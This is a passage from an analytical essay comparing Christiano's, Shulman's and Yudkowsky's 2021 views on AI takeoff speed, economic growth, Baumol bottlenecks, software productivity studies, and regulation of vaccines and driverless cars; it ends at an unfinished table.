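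Another of Yudkowsky's objections to arguing from trends was that a trend can continue while the conclusion people draw from it turns out to be false. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10 trillion operations per second, and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would provide this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about AI, because he had left out the algorithms. Christiano read Moravec's book as predicting human-level AI in about 2030, which he thought was a pretty good forecast for its time. They couldn't agree on whether the method had failed because they disagreed about what Moravec had predicted.

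Whether a discount based on past technologies applies to AI depends on how different AI is from them. Bensinger argued in the follow-up chat that a technology drawn at random from history will have a fairly low impact, but that this tells you little once you know which technology you are dealing with. He was talking about sudden jumps, but the same reasoning applies to the discount. The discount could be larger than usual if people whose jobs are at risk resist strongly, and smaller if profits are very high.

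Yudkowsky relied on history here too. He said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", yet he expected the economy to handle weaker AI as badly as it handles everything else. These views are consistent if weaker AI is an ordinary technology, but then Shulman can also justifiably discount its economic impact by an ordinary amount.

Shulman and Yudkowsky agreed that the discount should shrink as AI improves. Shulman expected later AI to manage its own introduction, and Yudkowsky expected AGI to bypass human institutions. The usual discount is a sensible first guess for a chatbot that a bank has to buy, install and supervise, but a much worse one for an AI that could reorganise the bank by itself. They disagreed about how much the economy would gain from AI before AI reached that point.

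## Christiano's position, and where Shulman parts from both men

Christiano also expected an intelligence explosion, but he thought AI would already be transforming the economy when it came. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a post written before the 2021 chats, he said most of the disagreement was about the period before anyone builds powerful AGI. He believed weaker AI would have "radically transformed the world" by then.

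### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives this as Christiano's own summary of his position. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The word "complete" matters because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it doubles.

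If world output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth, Christiano is right, because output has already multiplied by 2.2 before the fifth year starts. If it instead grows by 4%, 5%, 8% and 15% before the year in which it doubles, he is wrong, because output has risen by only 36% over those four years. Even so, the 15% growth is about four times the usual rate and would have been obvious, so people can have some warning even if his prediction fails.

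Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but it is slow only by comparison. He told Yudkowsky that most people would call the four-year doubling itself the end times.

Alexander reports that Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Christiano himself put the chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 30%, and gave 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined. So he was about 70% confident of something that Yudkowsky was very confident wouldn't happen. That gap was wide enough for a bet, but Christiano disliked betting on GDP because Yudkowsky couldn't win until the world ended.

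Yudkowsky asked Christiano which less dramatic events his view ruled out before the four-year doubling. Christiano named factories that could build other factories in under two years, and automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help. He also ruled out an AI that was not economically valuable but could pass a competently run Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person. He added that such things could happen at the beginning of the four-year doubling. So if automated researchers appeared while the economy was growing at 3%, the boom would have to start almost at once.

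Christiano was less willing to rule out feats that earn no money. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on 22 September, Christiano gave a one-third chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world economy reached sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky, who expected no such growth, put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if AGI came within about five years and 65% if it took longer. A proof during ordinary growth would thus be at most twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky.

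### How long AI would need on its own

In their chat of 21 September, Christiano and colleagues discussed how long a given AI system would need to reach an explosion without human help. Christiano thought this time would fall along "a nice graph". His natural guess was that it would halve each year, given the current rate of progress in hardware and software.

If he is right, it makes no sense to start early. Suppose the best system available today would need eight years, and the time needed halves every year. If its developers start now, they finish in year eight. If they wait two or three years, they finish in year four, because the system available by then needs only two years or one. Waiting longer than three years delays the explosion past year four. The best time to start is when the system needs about 1.4 years, which is the halving time divided by ln 2. Christiano made the same point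 without the arithmetic when he said that building such an AI in 2021 would be a big engineering project, and that nobody was doing it because the AI would be "uselessly slow even if successful". The calculation also fits Cotra's account of his view, that an explosion lasting two years was likely and one lasting two hours was out of the question.

Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 would never produce an explosion, even with about a billion times as long to think. Christiano agreed, and said it would just keep writing web pages. The graph therefore can't extend back indefinitely, because at some point the time needed must drop from infinity to a finite number. Cotra suggested that the two men disagreed about the size of that number. Yudkowsky expected it to be small as soon as it was finite, while Christiano expected it to start large and keep falling. Christiano thought GPT-5, then a hypothetical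 model two generations ahead, would produce an explosion if asked, but would take a long time.

Cotra's version is clearer than a contrast between smooth and sudden progress because it lets both men accept one jump. It also reveals a gap in Christiano's case. Past progress in hardware and software is some evidence of how fast the time would fall once it was finite, but not of how long the first finite time would be. On that question, he offered only his impression that the minimum threshold was probably not hard to reach.

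Christiano also thought that AI and humans together would most likely make faster progress than AI alone, because each would supply what the other lacked. If an AI needs three years to design its successor alone but only one year with a team of researchers, a company will keep the researchers. AI research then speeds up while people are still doing part of it, and the rest of the economy has more time to benefit. But he didn't rest his case on this, and said he and Yudkowsky would still disagree if humans and AI contributed to progress quite separately.

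### The series of doublings

Christiano gave his series of doublings for that simpler case. The yearly doubling of AI output shortens to six months once AI takes over, then to three, and so on. The time taken by the first *n* doublings after the takeover, in years, is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

The doublings take no more than one year in total, however many there are. Output after *t* years is 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) times its level at the takeover, so it has doubled after six months, quadrupled after nine and grown twelvefold after eleven. The formula gives an infinite output at the end of the year, so it must stop applying before then.

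The one-year limit depends on each doubling taking half as long as the one before. If the first still took six months but each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, the doublings would take two years in total. At nine-tenths, they would take five. Christiano gave no evidence for the ratio of one half, and he didn't need to if the example is only meant to show what an explosion could look like.

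The series describes the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, not his forecast. It also assumed that earlier AI had had no physical effect on the economy. He considered this "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". In this scenario, AI would improve enormously within a year and most of the physical change would come afterwards, so his own forecast about GDP would be wrong.

He accepted that the end could be faster still if human investment also surged at the last moment, for example from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion. The final doublings under human control would then each take less than a year.

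### How big the AI industry gets first

Christiano doubted that so much investment would be left until the end. He thought that by the time AI was driving its own progress, making and researching hardware and software would probably account for 10–20% of GDP. In 2021 he put the computing hardware industry, including data centres and raw materials, at hundreds of billions of dollars, which was less than 1% of the roughly $100 trillion in annual world output. He guessed that building transformative AI would cost something like $10 trillion in total, and said that a lower cost would make a fast takeoff significantly more likely.

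This forecast is easier to check than the one about doublings, and it could come true without the other. Suppose these industries grew from 0.5% of world output to between 10% and 20% while everything else stayed the same. World output would rise by only 11–24%, well short of a four-year doubling, even if AI had become the largest investment project in history. Christiano didn't think GDP would capture the industry's importance. He joked that visiting "alien accountants" would value those companies at 80% of GDP or more.

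### The three views side by side

Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would make him fear he was in the Eliezerverse if it happened without world GDP having broken significantly upward three years earlier. Shulman replied, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." Christiano had predicted a long rise in GDP, but Shulman hadn't said how far ahead of AGI the economy would start growing faster.

The table compares what the three men said in the September chats. A dash means that he gave no answer.

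| | Christiano | Shulman | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Years of accelerating growth | Large gains from AI in many sectors | Ordinary growth, perhaps with some strangely powerful AI |
| World growth before the explosion | A doubling in four years, or about 19% a year | – | About 5% a year |
| From human-level AI to an explosion | Probably about two years, by Cotra's account | Less than a year | Anything from two hours to two years |
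| What regulation does | Slows housing and health care, which matter little at the start | Leaves room for AI in most sectors | Keeps weaker AI from changing the economy much; AGI bypasses it |
| What would count against the view | AI that could run a factory-building factory but has little economic effect; a clever idea that rescues a stalled approach | Huge kinks in programming or mathematics results, caused by one discovery | A factory that can fully duplicate itself; ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year |
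| How much rests on extending trends | Most of it | The forecast of AI progress, but not the estimate of economic gains | The next few years, but not the end |

The times in the third row don't start from quite the same point. Cotra asked about the transition from AI below human level to AI above it, while Shulman was talking about what happens after AI is broadly human-level. This may explain some of the difference between Shulman's answer and Christiano's.

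The last row separates Christiano and Shulman more clearly. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would extend trends "everywhere". He thought the best quick way to judge whether a prediction would prove accurate was to check whether it extended a trend and how far ahead it looked. Shulman also extended trends in AI performance, but expected more of them to change the further ahead he looked. He based his economic argument on his survey of sectors rather than on trends. Showing that long-run growth trends were useless for predicting AI's effects would therefore undermine much of Christiano's case but little of Shulman's.

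### What Shulman shares with each man

Shulman and Christiano agree that sudden jumps in technology are rare. In the follow-up chat, Shulman said that when thousands or millions of people contribute to progress, their separate advances mostly average out into a fairly steady trend. He and Christiano also agree that regulation still leaves many uses for AI.

Christiano and Shulman treat the regulated sectors differently. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong to keep bringing up houses and health care, because nobody expected explosive growth to begin there. He pointed to manufacturing instead, and expected AI to be used mostly to improve hardware and software. Shulman argued that AI could bring large gains even in construction and medicine, for instance by advising a licensed doctor. So a finding that AI had failed to improve health care would count against Shulman's survey of the economy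 but hardly affect Christiano's forecast.

Like Yudkowsky, Shulman expected human-level AI to lead to an explosion in less than a year. Christiano found it "very surprising" to suppose that AI working on itself could go very quickly from being far slower than humans to exploding within a year. He also seemed to expect AI of roughly average human ability to appear some time before the explosion. But the gap between him and Shulman may be smaller than it looks. Christiano was only guessing when he had the time an AI needed on its own halve every twelve months. If it halved every eight months instead, which is a small change, the best time to start would be when the AI needed slightly less than a year. Neither man made this argument.

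Shulman and Yudkowsky also had different reasons for expecting the last stage of takeoff to be fast. Shulman expected AI to help improve chips and software, which would in turn improve AI, with a "crazy scale-up at the end". His argument didn't depend on Yudkowsky's threshold.

Shulman was less definite about the length of this stage in 2024. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that having two years rather than two months, or six months rather than two, could make an enormous difference to safety work. He was explaining why extra time would be valuable, not making a new forecast, but he did treat two years as a possibility worth planning for.

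Shulman was also closer to Yudkowsky on the danger from AI. Cotra said that Shulman thought doom more likely than Christiano did, and had criticised Christiano for not being concrete enough. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about both of them. Cotra doubted that Christiano's vagueness explained why he and Shulman disagreed with Yudkowsky, since Shulman had noticed it too and still sided with Christiano on the disputed points.

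### What Shulman never committed himself to

In his log with Yudkowsky, Shulman doesn't adopt Christiano's doubling criterion or any other threshold for GDP. He claims that chatbots could more than double output, but gives no date or growth rate. He also gives no probability for a fast takeoff, no share of GDP for the AI industry and no minimum length for the period of large gains.

Suppose AI produces $3 trillion of value a year while world growth stays at 4%, and human-level AI then arrives and leads to an explosion eight months later. Christiano's forecast would be wrong, Yudkowsky would be right about GDP, and Shulman would be right about both the early gains and the speed of the final stage. If instead world output doubles in four years, and human-level AI then works alongside people for three years before an explosion, Christiano would be right, and Shulman would be right about the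 early gains but wrong about the final stage.

Someone could agree with everything Shulman said in the log and still expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. If an explosion comes within a year of human-level AI, weaker AI would have to produce nearly all of any four-year doubling before it. Shulman thought weaker AI would be worth a great deal, but he never said it would produce that much growth.

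## Whether bottlenecks keep automation from doubling output

Shulman said that chatbots could more than double GDP "even with strong Baumol effects". He later named Baumol arguments as the biggest objection economists raise to explosive growth from AI. If the work that AI can't do limits everything else, even great progress in some industries could leave total output well short of a doubling.

### Warehouses and programmers

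Yudkowsky raised the problem by saying that Amazon couldn't ship ten times as much if its warehouse costs fell to a tenth. Customers also pay for the goods, the van and the driver. If the warehouse accounts for 10% of the price of a toaster, cutting that cost to a tenth takes only 9% off the price, which is too little to make customers buy ten times as many toasters.

Shulman answered that Amazon had increased its sales faster than it had lowered its logistics costs, and still had a lot of market share to take. This is a good point about Amazon but a weaker one about GDP, because when Amazon sells a toaster that a local shop would otherwise have sold, people own no more toasters than before. The economy gains only when the workers no longer needed in the warehouse produce something else.

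His reply about translation and outsourcing is better, because a firm that can hire abroad can find workers for whichever stage of its business is short of them. But he expected hundreds of billions of dollars a year from this, and even $500 billion would be only about half of one percent of the world economy.

In the chat between Christiano and colleagues earlier that day, Yudkowsky had also said that ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world GDP much. He was less sure of this claim, because he thought a much better Codex could be useful in many parts of the economy. He also thought some of the bottlenecks were legal. He found it very plausible that GDP would double before AGI in a world with open borders and no laws restricting the supply of housing and medical care, though perhaps not within four years.

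### The Baumol effect and the elasticity of substitution

The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, works through prices. When factories become more productive and nursing doesn't, factory goods get cheaper relative to nursing. People then spend a growing share of their money on nursing, so further progress in factories adds less and less to total output.

The effect depends on how far inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other, as with vans and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, nobody switches to the cheaper input. At 0.5, an input whose relative price falls by 10% gains only about 5% in relative quantity, so its share of spending falls. At 1, shares of spending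 stay the same when prices change.

Suppose industries that make up a share *s* of the economy become *m* times as productive, while every worker and machine stays in the same industry. If the elasticity between these industries and the rest is 0.5, output is multiplied by

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

The same formula gives the average speed of a car trip. If a driver spends 40% of the time on the motorway and 60% on back roads, covering the motorway instantly would still leave 60% of the old time, so the average speed would rise by only two-thirds. Likewise, when *s* is 0.4, output can rise at most 1.67-fold, however large *m* gets. When *s* is 0.6 and *m* is 10, output rises about 2.2-fold. At this elasticity, AI has to transform more than half of the economy to double total output.

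The Baumol effect becomes visible when the same industries improve twice. In an economy that spends half its money on factory goods and half on nursing, a tenfold gain in factory productivity raises output by 82%. Factory goods then account for only 9% of spending, so a second tenfold gain raises output by just 9%.

At an elasticity of 1, the multiple is *m*ˢ instead, which has no upper limit. A tenfold gain in 40% of the economy would then raise output 2.5-fold, compared with 1.56-fold at an elasticity of 0.5.

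Yudkowsky's guess about programmers holds up under either assumption about elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so if ten times the programmers produced ten times the software, output would rise by 1.8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 4.7% at an elasticity of 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that AI does everything software now does, and with infinite productivity. GDP still rises by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. But the calculation treats software as one product among many. If the extra programmers wrote software that automated other industries, *s* would grow.

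### What happens when workers move

The formula has a large omission, since it leaves workers in industries that no longer need them. Suppose instead that labour is the only input and that anyone can do any job. At an elasticity of 0.5, the multiple becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/√*m*)²

With *s* at 0.4 and *m* at 10, the automated industries now need only 17% of workers instead of 40%. The workers they no longer need move to industries where labour is scarce, so output rises 1.89-fold instead of 1.56-fold. The share of the economy that AI must transform to make a doubling possible falls from 50% to 29%.

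The table applies these formulas to the industries Shulman listed. The first row covers the five industries, from manufacturing to finance, that made up 31% of US GDP, and the second adds health care and construction. The last row shows a larger share for comparison. Each entry is the number by which output is multiplied.

| Share transformed | Tenfold gain, workers stay | Tenfold gain, workers move | Unlimited gain, workers stay | Unlimited gain, workers move | Tenfold gain, elasticity 1 |
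|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| 42% | 1.61 | 1.97 | 1.72 | 2.97 | 2.63 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.88 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 3.98 |

If workers can't change industries and the elasticity is 0.5, gains in Shulman's industries can't double output, even with health care and construction included. If they can, a tenfold gain in all seven industries very nearly doubles it.

But a list of industries is a poor guide to what chatbots would do. A chatbot can't assemble a gearbox, so it wouldn't make a factory ten times as productive, but it could do office work in every industry, including those Shulman left out. Jones and Tonetti calculate a version of this case, supposing that half of labour's share of GDP, which is about two-thirds, pays for cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. If AI did that third of the economy's work with infinite productivity,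 output would rise by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only 18% at 0.3, the value they prefer.

In this calculation, the former office workers also stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining work, the labour available for it would double. In the same model, output would exactly double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 48% at 0.3. If investment eventually also doubled the machines and buildings used in the remaining tasks, output would triple at 0.5 and reach 2.4 times its original level at 0.3.

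So Shulman's claim can hold even with strong Baumol effects, but only with a lot of retraining and construction. An accountant can't learn to rewire a house by next week, and even with the skills she would need tools and a van. Shulman's idea of having AI coach manual workers would help with the lack of skills. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected this coaching to allow an enormous expansion even without good robots, until every worker was already serving as an AI's hands.

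The timing is a harder problem for his argument, because half the workforce couldn't change occupation in the year or less that he allowed between human-level AI and an intelligence explosion. Most of the retraining would therefore have to happen while AI research still needed people.

### Shulman's later answers

In the 2024 interview, Shulman first answered that many bottleneck arguments deny the premise that AI can learn any human occupation. Economists would tell him that even with unlimited research, a firm would still need marketing, management or entrepreneurs. But people do all of these jobs, he argued, so such an AI could do them too. He said several capable economists had unknowingly assumed that AI would fail at many jobs, and that some later revised their views considerably.

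This is a strong reply for full AGI, but it doesn't apply to the weaker AI that Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about in 2021, which by definition still can't do some of the things people do.

His historical argument applies to both. Agriculture once made up most of the economy, and its productivity rose so much that it is now a small part. The Baumol effect reduced the gains, yet people still became far richer. Automating most of today's economy should therefore bring large gains again. Jones and Tonetti offer some support, estimating that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain) would have disappeared. The estimate isn't settled, since *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution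 to growth at around half. Either way, the gains took decades, so the history is better evidence of how large they can get than of how quickly they come.

Shulman then considered a small bottleneck, an activity that AI can't improve and that starts as 1% of the economy. He thought that by the time its share had grown to 99%, and everything else had become a thousand or ten thousand times more plentiful, people's consumption must have risen at least a hundredfold.

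His hundredfold figure is almost exactly right at an elasticity of 0.5. A 9,800-fold gain in the other 99% of the economy brings the last activity to 99% of spending and multiplies output by 99. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise only about sevenfold if no workers moved into the last activity. A bottleneck this small can't keep output from doubling at either elasticity.

For automation not to bring large gains, he said, people would have to care only about something AI can't make more of, such as time with the original *Mona Lisa*. He gave more weight to production steps that take a fixed amount of time. A factory might have to wait for a crystal to grow or metal to cool, however many workers it had. He hadn't found a good example of a delay that would stop fast growth, because researchers can run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations, but he invited people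 to suggest one. Such delays would do more to limit how quickly output could double than how large it could eventually become.

### What the economic models predict

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, research makes machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, some of which are research. Growth speeds up, but people still do the remaining tasks and improve at them by only 0.5% a year. The economists call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest of them limits output.

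They run the model with two sets of assumptions. In the first, machines improve as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (An infinite income only means that the model has stopped describing a possible economy.)

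Both runs use an elasticity of 0.3, but machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the first and 9.5 points faster in the second. Someone can therefore accept strong complementarity and still expect very fast growth, if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks. They also point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as an elasticity below 1 predicts.

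Their estimate of how fast machines improve is much less reliable. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks businesses had automated each year, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines in private business may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quoted an earlier abstract in which machines improved at least five points a year faster. In the March version the gap is three points, and they warn that the numbers may change again.

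Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives more weight to AI development. The model connects investment in computing to better AI, better AI to automation, and automation to further growth and investment. It also includes adjustment costs, which make a sudden surge of investment expensive. Users choose their own assumptions, so the model has no single forecast. Jones and Tonetti list it among works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth.

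Shulman recommended an earlier paper by two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who tested common objections to growth of 30% a year or more. According to Shulman, they had difficulty finding plausible numbers for which AI that can replace human labour doesn't produce explosive growth. Their finding concerns AI much closer to AGI than the systems in Shulman's list of industries.

Critics of the weak-link forecasts mostly dispute how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper the post discusses. The higher forecast rests on one person's judgement about AI, so using a different elasticity wouldn't settle the disagreement.

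Other economists expect much less. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add under 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, replying to him, estimate 0.7. Over ten years, those rates would add up to about 1% and 7%, far less than a doubling.

Weak links also affect when the gains arrive. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. This fits Shulman's claim that the economic impact of AI grows faster than linearly. But it also gives Yudkowsky a reason to expect ordinary growth until late in automation, even if nobody regulates AI badly or wastes it.

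### What has happened in software

Software is a good place to look for these bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' work changed.

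The gains shrank at every stage. Among developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, lines of code rose about 17-fold. Commits, which are saved bundles of changes, rose by 180%, and pull requests, which are requests for colleagues to review and accept a change, rose by 150%. Projects per developer rose by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%.

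Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If that figure held for the whole economy and other inputs stayed fixed, even infinitely productive AI would have to cover seven-eighths of the economy to double output. The figure probably doesn't hold so widely, because households can often replace one purchase with another, while a software team can't replace testing with more code. Companies have also had little time to reorganise their work around the newest tools.

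The researchers then looked for the extra software in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose clearly in the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, inferred from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

This is good evidence that the amount of useful software doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code, but it probably understates AI's effect. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and a count of releases misses improvements within each one. As Quartz (2026) notes, code written today may ship weeks or months later, and autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

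*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

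The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. They attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and the second wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers gained 44% in newer code and 12% in code begun before 2022, though the 12% could be chance.

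Reviewing soon became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company also relied more on AI for reviewing. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, although that measure can miss hidden faults and code that becomes harder to maintain.

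This is a small example of what Shulman expected, with AI helping to remove an obstacle to its own use. But it doesn't show that customers got twice as much software, because He and colleagues counted pull requests. Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain at that stage in the GitHub data, but most of it had disappeared by the time developers released a product.

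## Whether laws, firms and governments would let AI in or hold it back

Yudkowsky thought the obstacles outside companies were bigger than bottlenecks inside them, such as code review. In his chat with Ngo on 14 September, he said that "bureaucratic sclerosis" limited GDP more than the state of technology did, so AI would raise output mainly where it found a way around a regulation. He could imagine AI lowering GDP by 5% if it were used to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem, but he didn't think it was nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff. He admitted he had no strong arguments for this yet.

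### The vaccine argument

In the Shulman and Yudkowsky log, Yudkowsky parodied Shulman's reasoning as too optimistic by writing what it would have predicted about Covid-19 in early 2020. In the parody, some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories well before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a vaccine, because the world has many regulatory regimes. Individuals, or countries like Israel, would pay high prices for early doses. Their experience would show that the vaccines worked, and other rich countries would stop copying one another's caution. If the FDA got in the way, President Trump, who already distrusted it, would overrule it.

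Each step in the parody sounds reasonable, and some of the steps did happen. The US government paid companies to manufacture doses before the FDA had authorised them, and Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials. The parody fails mostly in assuming that one country's boldness would spread to others, since Russia's decision didn't persuade American or European regulators to hurry.

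Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are in the most regulated tenth of sectors, which makes them a poor guide to warehouses or software. He also thought Yudkowsky was giving the authorities too little credit, because they had moved dramatically faster than normal, even if their performance was "abysmal" by any reasonable standard.

He then mentioned that he had lost an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control the pandemic under Trump, and won a bet that vaccine approval and deployment would be faster and more successful than ever before, because demand was so high. Two bets can't establish much, but the results may differ because controlling a pandemic takes cooperation from millions of people and hundreds of agencies, while a handful of companies with eager customers can develop a vaccine. Most of the uses of AI on Shulman's list are more like the vaccine in this respect.

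One reader of the log disputed that Covid-19 vaccines were developed at unprecedented speed. In 1957, American health officials gave manufacturers samples of a new influenza virus on 12 May, trials began in late July, and Britain had a vaccine in October. That took about five months, compared with about eleven for Covid-19. But supplies were small at first, and companies were adapting a familiar product, having made influenza vaccines since the 1940s. The reader concluded that Shulman's claim is right if influenza is left out. The forecaster Peter Wildeford surveyed important vaccines in 2017 and found that they took 29 years on average, and that the fastest, for rabies, took four.

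Another reader found a more basic fault in the parody. It describes heavily regulated countries that have many chances to do the sensible thing, whereas Shulman had listed work that no regulator was blocking. Even ten such chances can all fail for the same reason, such as officials everywhere being afraid of blame, but one willing company is enough to bring AI into a sector that is open.

The same reader estimated that the fastest countries took about ten months to get a vaccine into use. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had expected it to take several years. With immediate approval, it would have taken about three months. So high demand made the process much faster than expected, but regulation still roughly tripled the wait. A seven-month delay would use up much of Shulman's boom if AGI followed useful systems within a year or two.

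### Driverless cars

A sector may look open only because nobody can automate it yet. A third reader suggested that an industry might become regulated once computers were close to making it far more efficient. The reader wasn't sure how likely this was and didn't think housing was an example, but Yudkowsky's account suggests it was. He told Ngo that the technology to make cheap homes in factories already existed, and that conventional builders had successfully lobbied to ban it as it was starting to develop. If other industries behave like this, Shulman's 2021 survey only showed where established firms and workers didn't yet feel threatened.

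Driverless cars are a good test because both men discussed them and the technology has since improved much. Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that a car that could handle 99% of road situations would work in a new city that fenced out other cars. Nobody was building such a city, which he took as a sign that the economy was not open to new technology. He joked that people would have finished these cities four and a half years ago in a world with open borders and freer building laws.

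The missing cities are weak evidence about AI, though, because few developers would build a city for the sake of the cars even if the law allowed it. A new city costs many billions of dollars and needs employers, schools and residents, and cheap taxis would cover only a small part of the cost.

Cotra gave Yudkowsky a more general answer, that huge gains could come from lightly regulated industries that don't deal directly with the public, such as manufacturing, logistics, and hardware and software research. Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips, and nobody had stopped it. Yudkowsky thought that this use would soon reach its limit and that a much better Codex would matter more. But a better Codex would also be lightly regulated, so his reply supports her argument that regulation need not block large gains.

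Shulman thought regulators were keen to allow driverless cars once they were about as safe as human drivers, and pointed out that Tesla could already sell its Autopilot system. In his view, safety and cost held back Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet.

Events in California have mostly gone as he described. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over city officials' objections. That October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits, and its own researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had roughly 80% fewer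 injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas by February 2026. Other places have been more cautious. New York City's first permit for the company, issued in August 2025, allowed only eight cars and required a person at the wheel. Still, regulators in several large cities let the service grow as the technology improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators intervene as soon as automation is close to working.

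Another of Yudkowsky's forecasts has held up worse. On 14 September he told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and said only that such an outcome wouldn't surprise him. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix when he made the forecast, so it could only have been right if he meant cars in ordinary use across the country.

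But permission hasn't yet brought large economic gains. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo would provide about 21 million a year, which at $20 each would bring in roughly $420 million. Shulman valued driving at hundreds of billions of dollars, and $420 million is about 0.2% of $200 billion. As Shulman said, the law wasn't the main obstacle. Waymo has to buy and equip the cars, map each city and test the service there before it can sell many rides.

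Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would be ambitious enough. In a later chat with Ngo, he said they would build businesses that were mostly human labour plus one thing AI did well, take the profits and attempt nothing harder. He asked why anyone would take on housing or medicine when they could more easily make $36 billion from virtual girlfriends. Waymo is a counterexample, since Google started the project in 2009 and funded it through many years with hardly any revenue, but few companies have an owner that rich or patient.

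### New rules for open sectors

Since the 2021 exchange, lawmakers and unions have restricted AI in several kinds of work. Shulman or Yudkowsky had treated some of these as open to AI, and Shulman thought AI could enter others through a licence holder.

| Work | Later rule or proposal | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
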